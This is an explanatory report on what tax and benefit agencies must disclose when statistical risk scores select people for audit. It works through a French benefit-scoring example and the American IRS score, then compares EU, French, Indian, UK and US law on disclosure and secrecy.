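# What tax and benefit agencies must disclose when a risk score selects someone for audit

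## How a risk score leads to an audit and what can be disclosed about it

Tax authorities and benefit agencies receive far more returns and claims than their staff can check, so they must choose which to review. Many now use a risk score to help them choose. A risk score is a number that a statistical model gives to a person or tax return to estimate the chance or size of an error or fraud. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) reports that many American states already use such models to pick food-benefit cases for review. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, had 43 uses of AI for tax compliance and fraud detection in June 2025, 18 of them in operation, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO, 2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. In most of these uses, the software produces a score or recommendation, and an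 official then decides whether to open an audit. An audit here means any check of an individual's return or claim by an official, from a letter asking for pay slips to a home visit.

Agencies use risk scores at selection, when they choose whom to audit. An audit may later lead to a determination, which changes what the person owes or receives, or imposes a penalty. Much of the argument over what agencies must disclose arises because legal rights usually attach to the determination, not to selection.

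### One household, from the training data to the list

In an invented example, a French couple lives with their 20-year-old son, and only one partner works. They receive €260 a month of *prime d'activité*, a top-up for people on low wages. The family-benefit offices that pay it, the Caf, each month score every household registered with them.

The couple's score depends on audits of other people. The Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes how the agency built its current model from 12,000 randomly chosen files that officials then checked. In about 18 percent of the files, officials found an overpayment that totalled at least €600 and lasted at least six months, and the agency trained the model to distinguish these files from the rest. The model therefore predicts large overpayments, most of which may be honest mistakes, and it predicts fraud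 only to the extent that fraud causes them.

The agency fitted a logistic regression to these examples. This model adds up weighted variables and converts the sum into a probability. The sum is z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, where each x records a fact about the household and is multiplied by its weight b. The probability is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which is always between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 when z is 0.

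The agency publishes its weights as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.5 means that the fact multiplies the odds by 1.5. Before the agency began pre-filling income declarations, the ratios were 1.3 for a partner without work, 1.5 for a child over 19 at home, and 2.7 for a top-up of more than €250 a month. If everything else about the couple would put them at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, multiplying 1/9 by 1.3, 1.5 and 2.7 gives odds of about 0.585, or a probability of 37 percent.

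Even in this simple model, the top-up's effect in percentage points depends on the order in which the characteristics are added. Adding it first raises the couple's probability from 10 to 23 percent, a gain of 13 points, while adding it last raises it from 18 to 37 percent, a gain of 19. The weight is the same each time, but it moves the probability more when the sum is near zero. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* makes this point about earlier versions of the French model, and uses the raw sum to compare characteristics for that reason.

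Officials at the local office then receive a list of files ranked from highest to lowest score, but they may depart from it. They also weigh other information, plan home visits to reduce travel, and must leave a minimum interval between two model-driven audits of the same household. According to Caf figures, 166,000 audits came from the model in 2024, two thirds of them on documents and one third in person. The model accounted for under 5 percent of all document checks but 46 percent of in-person checks, which are more intrusive.

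A high score does not show the official what is wrong. Chohlas-Wood notes that reviewers using the American food-benefit models still have to search each case for errors, and that a case near the top of the ranking may contain none. Some systems provide more than a score. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury inspector who oversees the tax agency, describes an IRS model that suggests which three issues on a return most deserve attention. The examiner and a manager can add issues or remove them. Unlike the French models, this one is trained on relationships between the lines of current returns, not on past audits.

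### Why agencies audit some people at random

Agencies already do many audits that they could use to train their models, but officials opened those audits because something looked wrong. The results therefore provide little information about people nobody suspected, and a model trained on them would tend to select the kinds of people officials already suspected. Random audits avoid this because chance decides who is in the sample. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), a study with access to IRS data, trained its models on about 71,900 random audits from 2010 to 2014. It had 791,900 risk-selected audits from 2014 alone but did not use them for training.

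*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study of how to balance random audits against profitable ones, found that a model fitted only to random audits brought in between $1.3 million and $6.2 million less over its test runs than one that also used risk-selected audits. But adding risk-selected audits may worsen biases, according to the same paper. The French agency still fits its model only to random audits. It also freezes the model for several years so that the results of model-driven audits never feed back into it.

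Random audits are also the benchmark for deciding whether a model is worth having, since they show how many errors an agency would find by chance. But they subject people whom nobody suspects to audits, and the sample has to be large. Staff cuts threaten the sample size. IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits will mean too little data to train or retrain reliable models, particularly after tax laws change. An agency could in principle replace targeting entirely with random selection. Minutes of a working group of the Caf ethics committee describe selecting everyone with the same probability as the only alternative to using variables that reflect a household's economic situation, and as giving up targeting.

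### Thresholds and false positives

The threshold is the score above which a case goes to audit or onto an auditor's list. When officials work down a ranking, they don't need to set the threshold in advance, because it is the score they reach before they run out of time. The Caf notes that the more model-driven audits it does, the further down the list it goes. If the couple's office gets down to 0.35 this month, their score of 0.37 is just high enough for them to be selected. If their son had moved out, their score would be 0.28 and the office would not open their file.

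Small facts can therefore decide who is audited. Lighthouse Reports inferred a cut-off of about 0.6 for the older French models from agency statistics showing that 89 percent of flagged people scored at least that much. In the version used from 2014 to 2020, a person at 0.52 could pass the cut-off just because they had last emailed the agency three to four months earlier. After five months the score dropped again.

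A false positive is a person the model ranks as high risk but whose audit finds nothing. The number of false positives depends on how large an error must be to count. The French target is €600 over six months, the American food-benefit program ignored errors of up to $56 in fiscal year 2024, and *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* used a threshold of $200. False positives are common under any of these thresholds. Lighthouse Reports found that, of the more than 700,000 investigations the French model started from 2019, 35 percent led to a repayment and 17 percent showed that the agency owed the household money. At least 48 percent therefore led to neither result.

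Tax agencies track the same thing with the no-change rate, the share of audits that leave the return as it was. A better model does not necessarily lower this rate. TIGTA reported that a new model the IRS piloted for selecting individual returns brought in more tax per hour of examination but also led to more no-change audits, and that managers had not decided whether to deploy it. A risk score can help an agency avoid auditing honest people or raise money, and an agency that wants money may prefer to find a few large errors even if many of the returns it audits are correct.

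### Selection, determination and the cost of being checked

Suppose an official opens the couple's file and writes to ask for documents. The letter sets a deadline and warns that benefits will stop if they do not reply, but it may not explain why the office chose them. *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), by France's public ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, found that information on the origin and purpose of checks was approximate or missing. Some letters about income mismatches mentioned the tax data that had set off the check, while others mentioned only "a check of your file". In a check on documents, the official may correct the file without telling the couple beforehand. They then learn of the correction from the letter that revises their benefits and claims money back. That letter is the determination, which they can appeal.

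The law draws the line there because opening a file changes nobody's entitlement, an official takes that step even when software suggests it, and the audit itself is supposed to clear up a mistaken suspicion. If every selection were open to challenge, a person with something to hide could also stall the audit before it began.

This arrangement is weak because someone who did nothing wrong never gets a determination to challenge. In France, for example, benefit agencies may demand a person's statements directly from the bank. The Défenseur des droits explains that this demand does not count as a decision that harms the person, so its lawfulness comes up only in an appeal against some later decision. The agency does not have to disclose that it obtained the records unless it relies on them to stop a benefit or recover money. The health insurance fund routinely uses this power on people with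 state-backed supplementary cover, and it selects whom to check mainly with a trained algorithm. Each check begins with a request for twelve months of statements for everyone in the household. About 8 percent of checks turn up an anomaly, and the law does not require anyone to tell the people in the rest that their accounts were read.

Other audits are obvious to the person being checked. French inspectors can arrive unannounced, question neighbors and count toothbrushes to guess how many people live in a home, according to Lighthouse Reports. The ombudsman stresses that most people checked have committed neither fraud nor error, and cites 2024 figures from the family-benefit offices, which found 49,000 cases of fraud in 2.5 million checks. That is about 2 percent of checks, but the figures don't measure honest error.

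The American evidence concerns the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-wage workers that the IRS audits mostly by mail. By the calculation in Procedurally Taxing's *How Did We Get Here*, about 28,000 eligible people, 12 percent of the closed audits for tax year 2018, had to document their eligibility. Eligible people can also lose the credit, because many claimants forfeit it by not answering the letter or not sending enough papers, as Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2023) document in *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners*. Using partly random features of the selection process to compare similar people, they also found that those audited were less likely in later years to claim the credit or to file a return at all. Calculations of audit costs seldom include these burdens. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, for example, measures the IRS's costs as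 the auditor's time and wages, and notes that it leaves out the burden on taxpayers.

French law requires agencies to mention the use of an algorithm in individual decisions that rest on one, but French institutions disagree about whether this rule covers a score used only to select people for audit. The health insurance fund and the farm workers' fund dispute that it applies to them, while the Défenseur des droits holds that it applies whenever an algorithm helped to choose the file.

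### Seven levels of disclosure and four audiences

"Transparency" can mean anything from an entry in a public register to a personal letter giving reasons. Seven levels cover this range, and the invented couple's case illustrates them here.

| Level | What the agency reveals | For the couple |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | That a model exists | The office uses a model to choose files |
| 2 | Its purpose and data sources | It predicts large overpayments from benefit records |
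| 3 | Its variables | A child over 19 at home is one of them |
| 4 | Its weights or code | Such a child multiplies the odds by 1.5 |
| 5 | The threshold | Officials got down to 0.35 this month |
| 6 | The person's own score | 0.37 |
| 7 | The reasons for that score | Without the son at home it would have been 0.28 |

Levels 1 to 5 describe the model and can go to everyone (public disclosure), while levels 6 and 7 concern one person (individual explanation). The two overlap because anyone with the variables, the weights and their own file can work out their own score. They need the threshold only to know whether the score was high enough to trigger an audit. But a person who is told only their score, such as 0.37, learns nothing about how the model produced it.

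Agencies' disclosures vary widely on this scale. GAO published details of 57 IRS uses of AI, which reaches levels 1 and 2 for those systems, but the IRS's internal list of 126 included 65 that were too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research. The American tax return score remains largely secret. The Caf reached level 4 in 2026 by putting the source code of its new model online. An agency can disclose only what it has written down, and GAO found in an earlier review that the IRS had not finished documenting key components and technical specifications of the AI models it was testing to choose its research audits.

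The right level of disclosure also depends on who is asking. The public needs to judge whether the policy is fair and lawful, and can do much of that without seeing anyone's personal score. The person selected needs to know what to answer and what to contest, so one sentence on what triggered the check may help more than a list of weights. In France, that sentence sometimes already exists, because the investigator's report must record what prompted the inquiry. However, agencies do not systematically send the report out, and many complaints to the ombudsman are about the difficulty of getting it.

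A regulator, meaning any official body that supervises the agency, can see everything in confidence. TIGTA's inspectors, for example, examined the IRS selection models and then blacked out passages about them in the public version of their report. A court deciding whether the agency acted lawfully toward one person is harder to inform in confidence, because both sides normally see what the judge sees. In *Balancing innovation and integrity*, Guglyuvatyy (2025) includes the agency's own staff among those who need explanations, and reports that the Australian tax office has acknowledged that its staff are becoming less able to explain AI-driven outcomes.

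In *Governing AI in Tax Administration*, Shams (2026) finds that the legal conditions for using AI in tax administration are not specified fully enough. Shams argues that Dutch, British and European human rights law nonetheless converge on requiring explicit legal authority, transparency that people can understand, meaningful human oversight and effective redress.

Another question is whether secrecy prevents gaming, which means changing what one reports or does to lower a score without becoming more compliant. A former IRS commissioner, writing in The Tax Adviser's *A risk framework for AI use in tax administration and preparation*, warns that more openness makes a system easier to explain but could help bad actors evade it. The danger depends on the variable. The couple, for example, could stop mentioning their son to the agency, but they could not easily hide a top-up that the agency itself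 pays.

It is unclear whether explanation tools can give the reasons the law requires. Even in a logistic regression with published weights, the couple's top-up accounted for 13 or 19 points, depending on the order in which the terms were added. The food-benefit model that Chohlas-Wood tested combines many small decision trees, so it has no single weight for any variable that an agency could print in a letter.

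## Laws that require agencies to explain automated scoring

Most duties under laws on automated scoring depend on whether selecting someone for an audit counts as a decision about that person, and few of these laws settle that question. The European Union has two relevant general laws, its data protection regulation and its AI Act. France, India and the United Kingdom have more specific rules. In the United States, federal agencies follow executive policy that a later administration can withdraw.

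### What the GDPR gives a person who asks

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Articles 13 and 14 require an organization to tell people how it uses their data, and Article 15 lets people request their data and further details. Under all three, an organization that makes automated decisions covered by Article 22 must disclose this and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences for the person.

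Article 22 of the GDPR covers a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An agency can argue that selecting someone for audit meets neither condition, because an official opens the file and opening it doesn't change anyone's entitlement. The first argument is weaker now that the EU's Court of Justice has held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The strength of the second argument depends on the audit, since a letter asking for one pay slip affects a household far less than an unannounced home visit or a suspended payment.

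Even where Article 22 applies, the phrase about logic is vague and doesn't mention variables, weights or a threshold. A recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but creates no right by itself, refers to an explanation of the decision reached. On the wording alone, an agency could give only a general description (level 2) or go as far as giving reasons for the individual score (level 7). The Court of Justice has since required organizations to explain how they actually used the person's data.

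Even when a score falls outside Article 22, the agency must tell the person the purpose of the processing (level 2). Article 14 lifts this duty where a law expressly provides for the agency to get the data from someone else, as tax laws often do for data from employers and banks. Under Article 15, a person can also request a copy of their personal data, which includes a risk score attached to their name. The guidelines on profiling that EU data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 treat the profile as something the person may see. The invented French couple could therefore obtain their score of 0.37 (level 6) without any explanation of how the model produced it.

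Article 23 allows EU and national lawmakers to restrict all these rights on certain grounds, including taxation and social security. Any restriction must be set out in legislation, respect the essence of the rights, and be necessary and proportionate. Article 22 also permits fully automated decisions that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards, and its recital gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example.

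In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to amend the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, warns that the change would make automated decisions easier. The effect on tax and benefit agencies would probably be small, because the exception they rely on, authorization by law, appears in both the current and the proposed text.

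A proposed change to Article 15 could matter more to people facing an audit. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*, an organization could refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses data protection rights for purposes other than protecting their data. An agency might try that argument against someone who requests their score to contest an audit. Governments were still negotiating the package in May 2026, when the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) set out a revised compromise text. Until the EU adopts an amendment, the original articles apply.

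### Why the AI Act covers benefit scores and mostly leaves out tax scores

Most duties in the AI Act of 2024 apply to AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, and Annex III lists high-risk uses. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" those benefits, but it does not mention selecting people for audit.

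The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include the example of a system that analyzes benefit applications for irregularities or signs of fraud and flags some for a case handler. The Commission classifies this system as high-risk because the flag determines whether an application faces further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The example concerns new applications, whereas France's Caf scores households already receiving benefits. But the Commission also counts eligibility checks made after the first decision, including those that end in a demand for repayment, so the Caf's score would very likely qualify as high-risk.

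An agency cannot avoid the classification by having an official work through the list, because under the draft guidelines human involvement does not change a system's purpose. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but Article 6(3), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, denies that exemption to any system that profiles people. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, as in a household's risk score.

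The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft when the Commission invited comments until July 23, 2026, and even final guidelines would not bind a court. It is also uncertain whether a logistic regression is an AI system. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on that definition exclude well-established methods such as linear or logistic regression when they are used to speed up or approximate optimization. It is doubtful that this exclusion covers a model trained on past audits to rank people, but an agency could rely on it.

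Tax scores fall outside the high-risk category for two reasons. Point 5(a) does not cover them because assessing tax is not paying a benefit, and the Commission's draft guidelines exclude even tax remission, which may help a household just as much. Point 6 of the annex covers law enforcement, but recital 59 excludes systems that tax and customs authorities use for administrative proceedings. The draft guidelines apply this exclusion to compliance checks "that are not punitive in nature". Their closest example to a tax audit score is a customs system that estimates which goods are likely to break import rules, and the Commission does not classify it as high-risk.

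*Recital 58* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) justifies protecting benefit claimants on the grounds that they typically depend on the benefits and are vulnerable in relation to the authorities that pay them. But the distinction between claimants and taxpayers is a poor guide to the harm an audit does. Taxpayers as a group are less exposed, since they are mostly defending income they already have, but a low-paid worker waiting for a tax refund may need it as badly as a claimant needs a top-up. The distinction also depends on the type of payment rather than the office that makes it, so a tax office that also pays a childcare benefit could run one score under the high-risk rules and another outside them.

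*Slipping Through the Cracks* examined whether the draft Act's purpose required treating tax systems as high-risk despite its wording. Rizzo and Hassan (2024) found it unclear whether the Act's risk management rules could effectively extend to tax authorities, and warned about the lower risk class given to tax systems.

The tax exemption is not complete. If an authority has both administrative and criminal powers, point 6 applies when the authority intends a system to be used for law enforcement and the use is on the list. A model built to find suspects for prosecution could therefore be high-risk as profiling in the detection of crime. The line is hard to draw because a routine tax check can turn into a criminal case. The Commission notes that a country's own label for an offense does not settle whether it is criminal. Courts also consider the nature of the offense and the severity of the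 penalty, and one of the cases the Commission cites concerned Swedish tax surcharges. Yet the draft also excludes administrative offenses from point 6, so it is uncertain whether point 6 covers a model that leads to heavy tax penalties.

Article 5 of the Act, which applies to both tax and benefits, bans social scoring. This means rating people over time by their behavior or personal characteristics, where the rating leads to unjustified treatment or to harm in an unrelated setting. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* illustrate the ban with two examples from fraud detection, a tax tool that selects returns partly by people's social habits or internet connections and a welfare score that uses facts such as a spouse's ethnic origin. An agency may still score people on lawfully collected data that are relevant to the benefit. The ban limits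 which variables an agency may use, but it doesn't give anyone a right to see them.

### What the high-risk rules would disclose, and when

If a benefit score is high-risk, Article 26(11) requires the organization using the system to tell people that it uses high-risk AI to make or help make decisions about them. This is level 1 disclosure, but because it covers systems that help make decisions, an agency cannot avoid it by arguing that an official had the last word. Article 27 requires a public body to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use, including who is affected, what could go wrong and how staff will oversee the system, and to send the assessment to a supervisory authority. Under Article 49, public authorities must also register their use of the system in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment that the public can read. Together, these duties reach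 level 2 for everyone.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes furthest, giving a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI system played in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be solely automated, so an agency cannot refuse an explanation merely because an official took part. Someone selected for audit would still have to persuade a court that opening the audit had a significant effect on them. Their claim would be strong if the agency suspended their payments during the audit, but weak if it asked for documents and found nothing.

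Article 86 of the AI Act does not mention variables or weights, and an office might satisfy it with a paragraph saying that a model ranked the file highly and an official then found undeclared income. EU or national law can also provide exceptions. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it elsewhere, so Article 86 adds less if courts read Article 15 of the GDPR broadly. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) doubted that the right would have much practical effect. Some governments are nonetheless preparing for requests, and the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) is a manual for answering them.

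In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's third chapter for systems on the Annex III list from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. Articles 26 and 27 belong to Section 3, so the requirements for a personal notice and an impact assessment are also postponed.

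Articles 49 and 86 are not in the postponed sections. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that duties the amendments do not address keep their original dates, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows no change to the text. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since August 2, 2026. But Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is in Section 1 and does not apply to these systems until December 2027. An agency can argue that no system falls under Article 86 until then. A claimant can answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that the list already exists. The agency's argument is probably stronger, because the annex takes effect through Article 6.

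Agencies may have even longer for older systems. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2, 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply, unless they significantly changed the design before then. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the 2026 amendments clarify which systems qualify for this grace period. An agency that leaves its model unchanged for several years, as the Caf does, could be among the last required to give explanations under the Act.

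### The four items in the French code

French law is more exact. The duty to mention an algorithm in any individual decision that rests on one comes from article L311-3-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration. The person can then ask for the rules and main features of the processing. A decree published in the Journal officiel (2017) lists what the agency must supply, in intelligible form:

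- the degree to which the algorithm contributed to the decision, and how;
- the data it processed and their sources;
- the parameters and, where there are any, their weights, as applied to the person's situation;
- the operations the processing carried out.

For the couple, a complete answer would explain that a model ranked their file and an official chose to open it. It would identify the data used about the non-working partner, the son and the top-up, give the weights of 1.3, 1.5 and 2.7, and show how the calculation produced 0.37. This covers levels 1 to 4 and, in effect, levels 6 and 7. The list does not include the threshold. An office could plausibly argue that a cut-off set by staff time is not part of the processing, while the couple could argue that it is a parameter. The agency may also withhold anything whose disclosure would breach a legally protected secret.

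*Les algorithmes publics*, a government guide from data.gouv.fr, notes that the duty extends to companies and associations. The GDPR and point 5(a) of the AI Act protect only individuals. That includes self-employed people but not incorporated small businesses.

Etalab (2020), the French state's open data office, explains that since July 2020 a fully automated decision without the required notice is void. This penalty does not apply when an official took part in the decision, which removes the main incentive to comply. French law also requires all but the smallest agencies to publish online the rules behind the main algorithms they use for individual decisions. According to a ministerial answer in the records of the Assemblée nationale, the tax authority has published the source code that calculates income tax and several other taxes. The published code does not show how the authority chooses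 whom to audit.

The Défenseur des droits and two benefit funds disagree over whether the code covers selection. The decree requires agencies to disclose the "degree" of the algorithm's contribution, which only makes sense if the duty extends to decisions that a human took with a model's help. This supports the ombudsman's view that selection is covered. But the code applies only to individual decisions, and an audit that finds nothing may never produce one. Someone the Caf asks to repay money can at least argue that the score contributed to that decision.

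### India: the flagged information comes first

India requires disclosure at an earlier stage, before the tax office reopens a closed year because it suspects that some income escaped tax. Under section 148A of the Income-tax Act 1961, the officer must ask the person to show cause why the office should not reopen the case before issuing a reopening notice, and must send the information that suggests untaxed income with that letter. The Act defines this information to include whatever reaches the officer under the central tax board's risk management strategy, so it covers cases that a model or data-matching system flagged. The person can reply, and the officer must then decide, with a senior official's approval, whether the case is fit to reopen. A new income tax act that replaced the 1961 Act in April 2026 keeps the procedure.

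If a bank reports a large cash deposit that does not appear on a shopkeeper's return, the shopkeeper would learn of the deposit before the audit began and could show that it was a loan. This disclosure is level 7 in a practical sense, because it gives a reason the person can answer. It includes no weights, score or threshold, and the office does not have to explain why this deposit attracted attention when a similar one did not. Such disclosure works well when a single mismatch triggers the audit, but poorly when a score sums many small weights. It also covers only reopened cases, and the office follows a different procedure when it selects a recent return for scrutiny.

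### The United Kingdom: a narrower right and a public register

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British version of Article 22. Organizations may now use most kinds of data to make solely automated decisions that significantly affect people, provided they give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Sensitive data such as health records remain under tighter limits. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and organizations must consider how far it rests on profiling when judging this. That would make it harder to claim meaningful involvement by an official who approves every name on a list without looking. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the information must be, and these safeguards do not apply where an official does weigh each case. Separate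 British legislation lets agencies withhold the classifications that tax and benefit risk systems give to people, to the extent that disclosure would stop those systems from working.

A policy, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, requires central government departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. The record describes the tool's purpose, its place in the decision process, its data and its risks, which is level 2 and sometimes level 3 disclosure. The standard covers tools used for selecting people for audit because it applies according to a tool's influence, not the legal status of the decision. But departments may omit details that would undermine fraud detection, and the records contain nothing about any individual.

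### The United States: audit selection counts, but nobody has to tell the taxpayer

Unlike the EU, US federal policy presumes that AI used to select taxpayers for audit is "high-impact." The current rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which OMB, the White House budget office, issued in April 2025. The IRS (2026) applies them through section 10.24.1 of its staff manual, dated February 10, 2026. The manual extends the presumption to any system that "informs or influences whether a taxpayer will be subject to audit" or which parts of a return the audit covers, and to systems that detect fraudulent use of government services or decide whether people remain eligible for benefits. Its definition of AI expressly includes simple models, so a logistic regression would count, but a set of rules written entirely by people would not.

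The IRS must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor their performance, train staff, provide human oversight, consult users and the public, and offer "consistent remedies or appeals". Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reports that agencies had until April 2026 to bring such systems into compliance or shut them down.

The presumption can be rebutted. The full definition requires the output to be a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect. The manager responsible for a system can conclude that an audit score is only one input to an examiner's choice, but must record the reasons. A review team examines that conclusion, and an internal board makes the final decision. The Treasury's chief AI officer can also waive individual requirements, but must certify each waiver every year.

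The manual does not require the IRS to tell taxpayers that a model selected them. The 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits. Without notice, taxpayers cannot easily use their right to a remedy, because an ordinary audit letter gives them no reason to suspect that a model was involved. The public gets more information than the individual taxpayer does, because the manual requires the IRS to keep its inventory of AI uses and to write the entries for laypeople.

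The memorandum also covers only federal agencies. States run the food-benefit program, so a state office that uses a model to choose cases does not have to follow the memorandum.

### How far each law reaches

No provision clearly requires an agency to disclose its threshold (level 5). The French code is the only one of these laws that mentions weights. The table shows which of the seven levels each law reaches.

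| Law or policy | Does it cover selection? | For the public | For the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, ordinary notice and access | Yes, unless a law restricts it | None | 2, and 6 on request |
| GDPR, "logic involved" | Only if selection is a solely automated decision with significant effects | None | Between 2 and 7 |
| AI Act, Articles 26(11), 27 and 49 | Yes for benefits, under draft guidelines; mostly no for tax | 1 and 2 | 1 |
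| AI Act, Article 86 | Unsettled for benefits; mostly no for tax | None | 7, main elements only |
| French code | Disputed | 3 and 4, for main algorithms | 1 to 4, 6 and 7, mostly on request |
| Indian reopening procedure | Yes, for reopened cases | None | 7, the flagged facts only |
| UK Act of 2025 | Only without meaningful human involvement and with significant effects | None | Not specified |
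| UK transparency standard | Yes, if the tool has significant influence | 2, sometimes 3 | None |
| US memorandum and IRS manual | Yes, for federal agencies | 1 or 2, with exemptions | None |

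## Laws that keep audit selection criteria secret

Many disclosure duties exempt information that another law protects, and tax codes often contain such a law. The reason is nearly always the fear that people would use the criteria to avoid audits. The United States, Germany, Spain, France and the United Kingdom all accept this reason, but they differ on how much an agency must prove before it refuses disclosure and whether a judge can check the refusal.

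### The American tax return score

The IRS has scored returns since the 1960s with a discriminant function, or DIF. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1999) describes it as one of many sources of returns for audit. Hiniker's *The Selection of Returns for Audit by the IRS* lists others, including reports from employers and banks, refund claims, audits of related returns and, to a limited extent, chance.

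A discriminant function is a formula that separates two groups, in this case audited returns on which the tax changed substantially and audited returns on which it did not. In the textbook form, the score is a weighted sum of figures from the return, D = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. The weights are the ones that maximize (m₁ − m₀)² / (s₁² + s₀²), where m₁ and m₀ are the groups' average scores and s₁² and s₀² are their variances. This makes the gap between the averages as large as possible relative to the spread within each group. A new return with a high score resembles those on which auditors found errors. D is not a probability, but the IRS only needs to rank returns.

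The weights come from the audited returns, so anyone who had those returns and knew the method could approximate the formula. An agency that wants to keep its formula secret therefore has a reason to withhold its training data too, and the main American dispute was about that data.

### How the Longs won the data and Congress took it back

The Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program was a series of national studies in which the IRS audited samples of returns to measure how well people obeyed the tax laws. The IRS published statistical tables from the studies. Susan and Philip Long sued for the computer tapes behind the tables, with the taxpayers' identities removed, under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone a right to federal records unless an exemption applies.

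In *Long v. IRS* (1979), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled mostly for the Longs. Section 6103 of the tax code protects "return information" but excludes data that cannot identify a taxpayer, so the court held that properly edited tapes were not protected. The IRS had estimated the cost of editing and copying at $160,000, but about $150,000 of that was for some 200,000 paper check sheets, most of which the Longs did not want. The court also rejected the argument that the published tables were enough, since nothing showed that they contained every useful conclusion. It asked the lower court to decide whether someone could still recognize individual taxpayers from the remaining figures.

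The risk that taxpayers would game audit selection played little part in that ruling. The lower court had identified no public harm from disclosure beyond expense and inconvenience. The Longs then won an order in a parallel case for copies of the tapes that the IRS had given to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national income accounts. The Supreme Court suspended the order, and Congress changed the law while the case was pending.

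Under the 1981 amendment to section 6103(b)(2), no law requires the IRS to disclose the standards it uses to select returns for audit, or the data it uses to set them, if the Secretary of the Treasury determines that disclosure "will seriously impair assessment, collection, or enforcement" of the tax laws. The House committee behind the amendment wrote that confidentiality outweighed any legitimate public interest in the data. Its report made clear that the change covered pending lawsuits, and the Longs' were the obvious target. TRAC, a research center that Susan Long later co-founded, reproduces the added sentence on its website.

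The amendment's wording leaves the decision to the Secretary. The government argued that a court could check only that the Secretary had made the determination, not whether it was correct. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *Long v. IRS* (1984). FOIA lets an agency withhold records under another secrecy statute only if that statute leaves the agency no discretion or limits its discretion, for example by setting criteria. The amendment sets a criterion, serious impairment, and the court reasoned that Congress was unlikely to have imposed a limit that nobody could enforce.

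A judge must therefore decide the question afresh, with the burden of proof on the IRS. The judge gives the commissioner's view some deference because the IRS is likely to understand the risk best, but the IRS must explain that view in detailed affidavits. The judge may read the records in private and hear the IRS without the Longs present. In this case the IRS feared that people could use the tapes to discover the DIF formula, but its affidavit did not explain why.

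Courts in other regions disagreed with each other. The Seventh Circuit had treated section 6103 as independent of FOIA, which lets a judge check only whether the agency's decision was arbitrary, while the Eleventh Circuit agreed with the Ninth. In the Longs' own case, the Supreme Court set aside another decision in 1988, according to *Long v. Internal Revenue Service*, a later Ninth Circuit ruling that denied them attorneys' fees.

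The IRS extends the protection to individual scores. Tax Notes' *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019) reproduces an email from an IRS lawyer who was asked about discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence. The lawyer advises that the statute covers a DIF score and that the IRS would withhold it. The email's quotation from the amendment stops just before the words about serious impairment.

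That condition matters for a single score, because one score gives only one equation with many unknown weights and so reveals very little. But if the formula were a simple weighted sum of 50 known figures, about 50 taxpayers who pooled their returns and exact scores could solve for every weight. The IRS thus has a plausible reason to refuse everyone, even though disclosing a score to any one person would do almost no harm.

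### The exemption for enforcement techniques

A second FOIA exemption, 7(E), covers records compiled for law enforcement, which includes civil enforcement such as tax audits. An agency may withhold such a record if it would disclose "techniques and procedures" for investigations or prosecutions, or guidelines for them whose disclosure "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law". The circumvention standard is easier to meet than serious impairment, because the agency has to show only a reasonable expectation of a risk.

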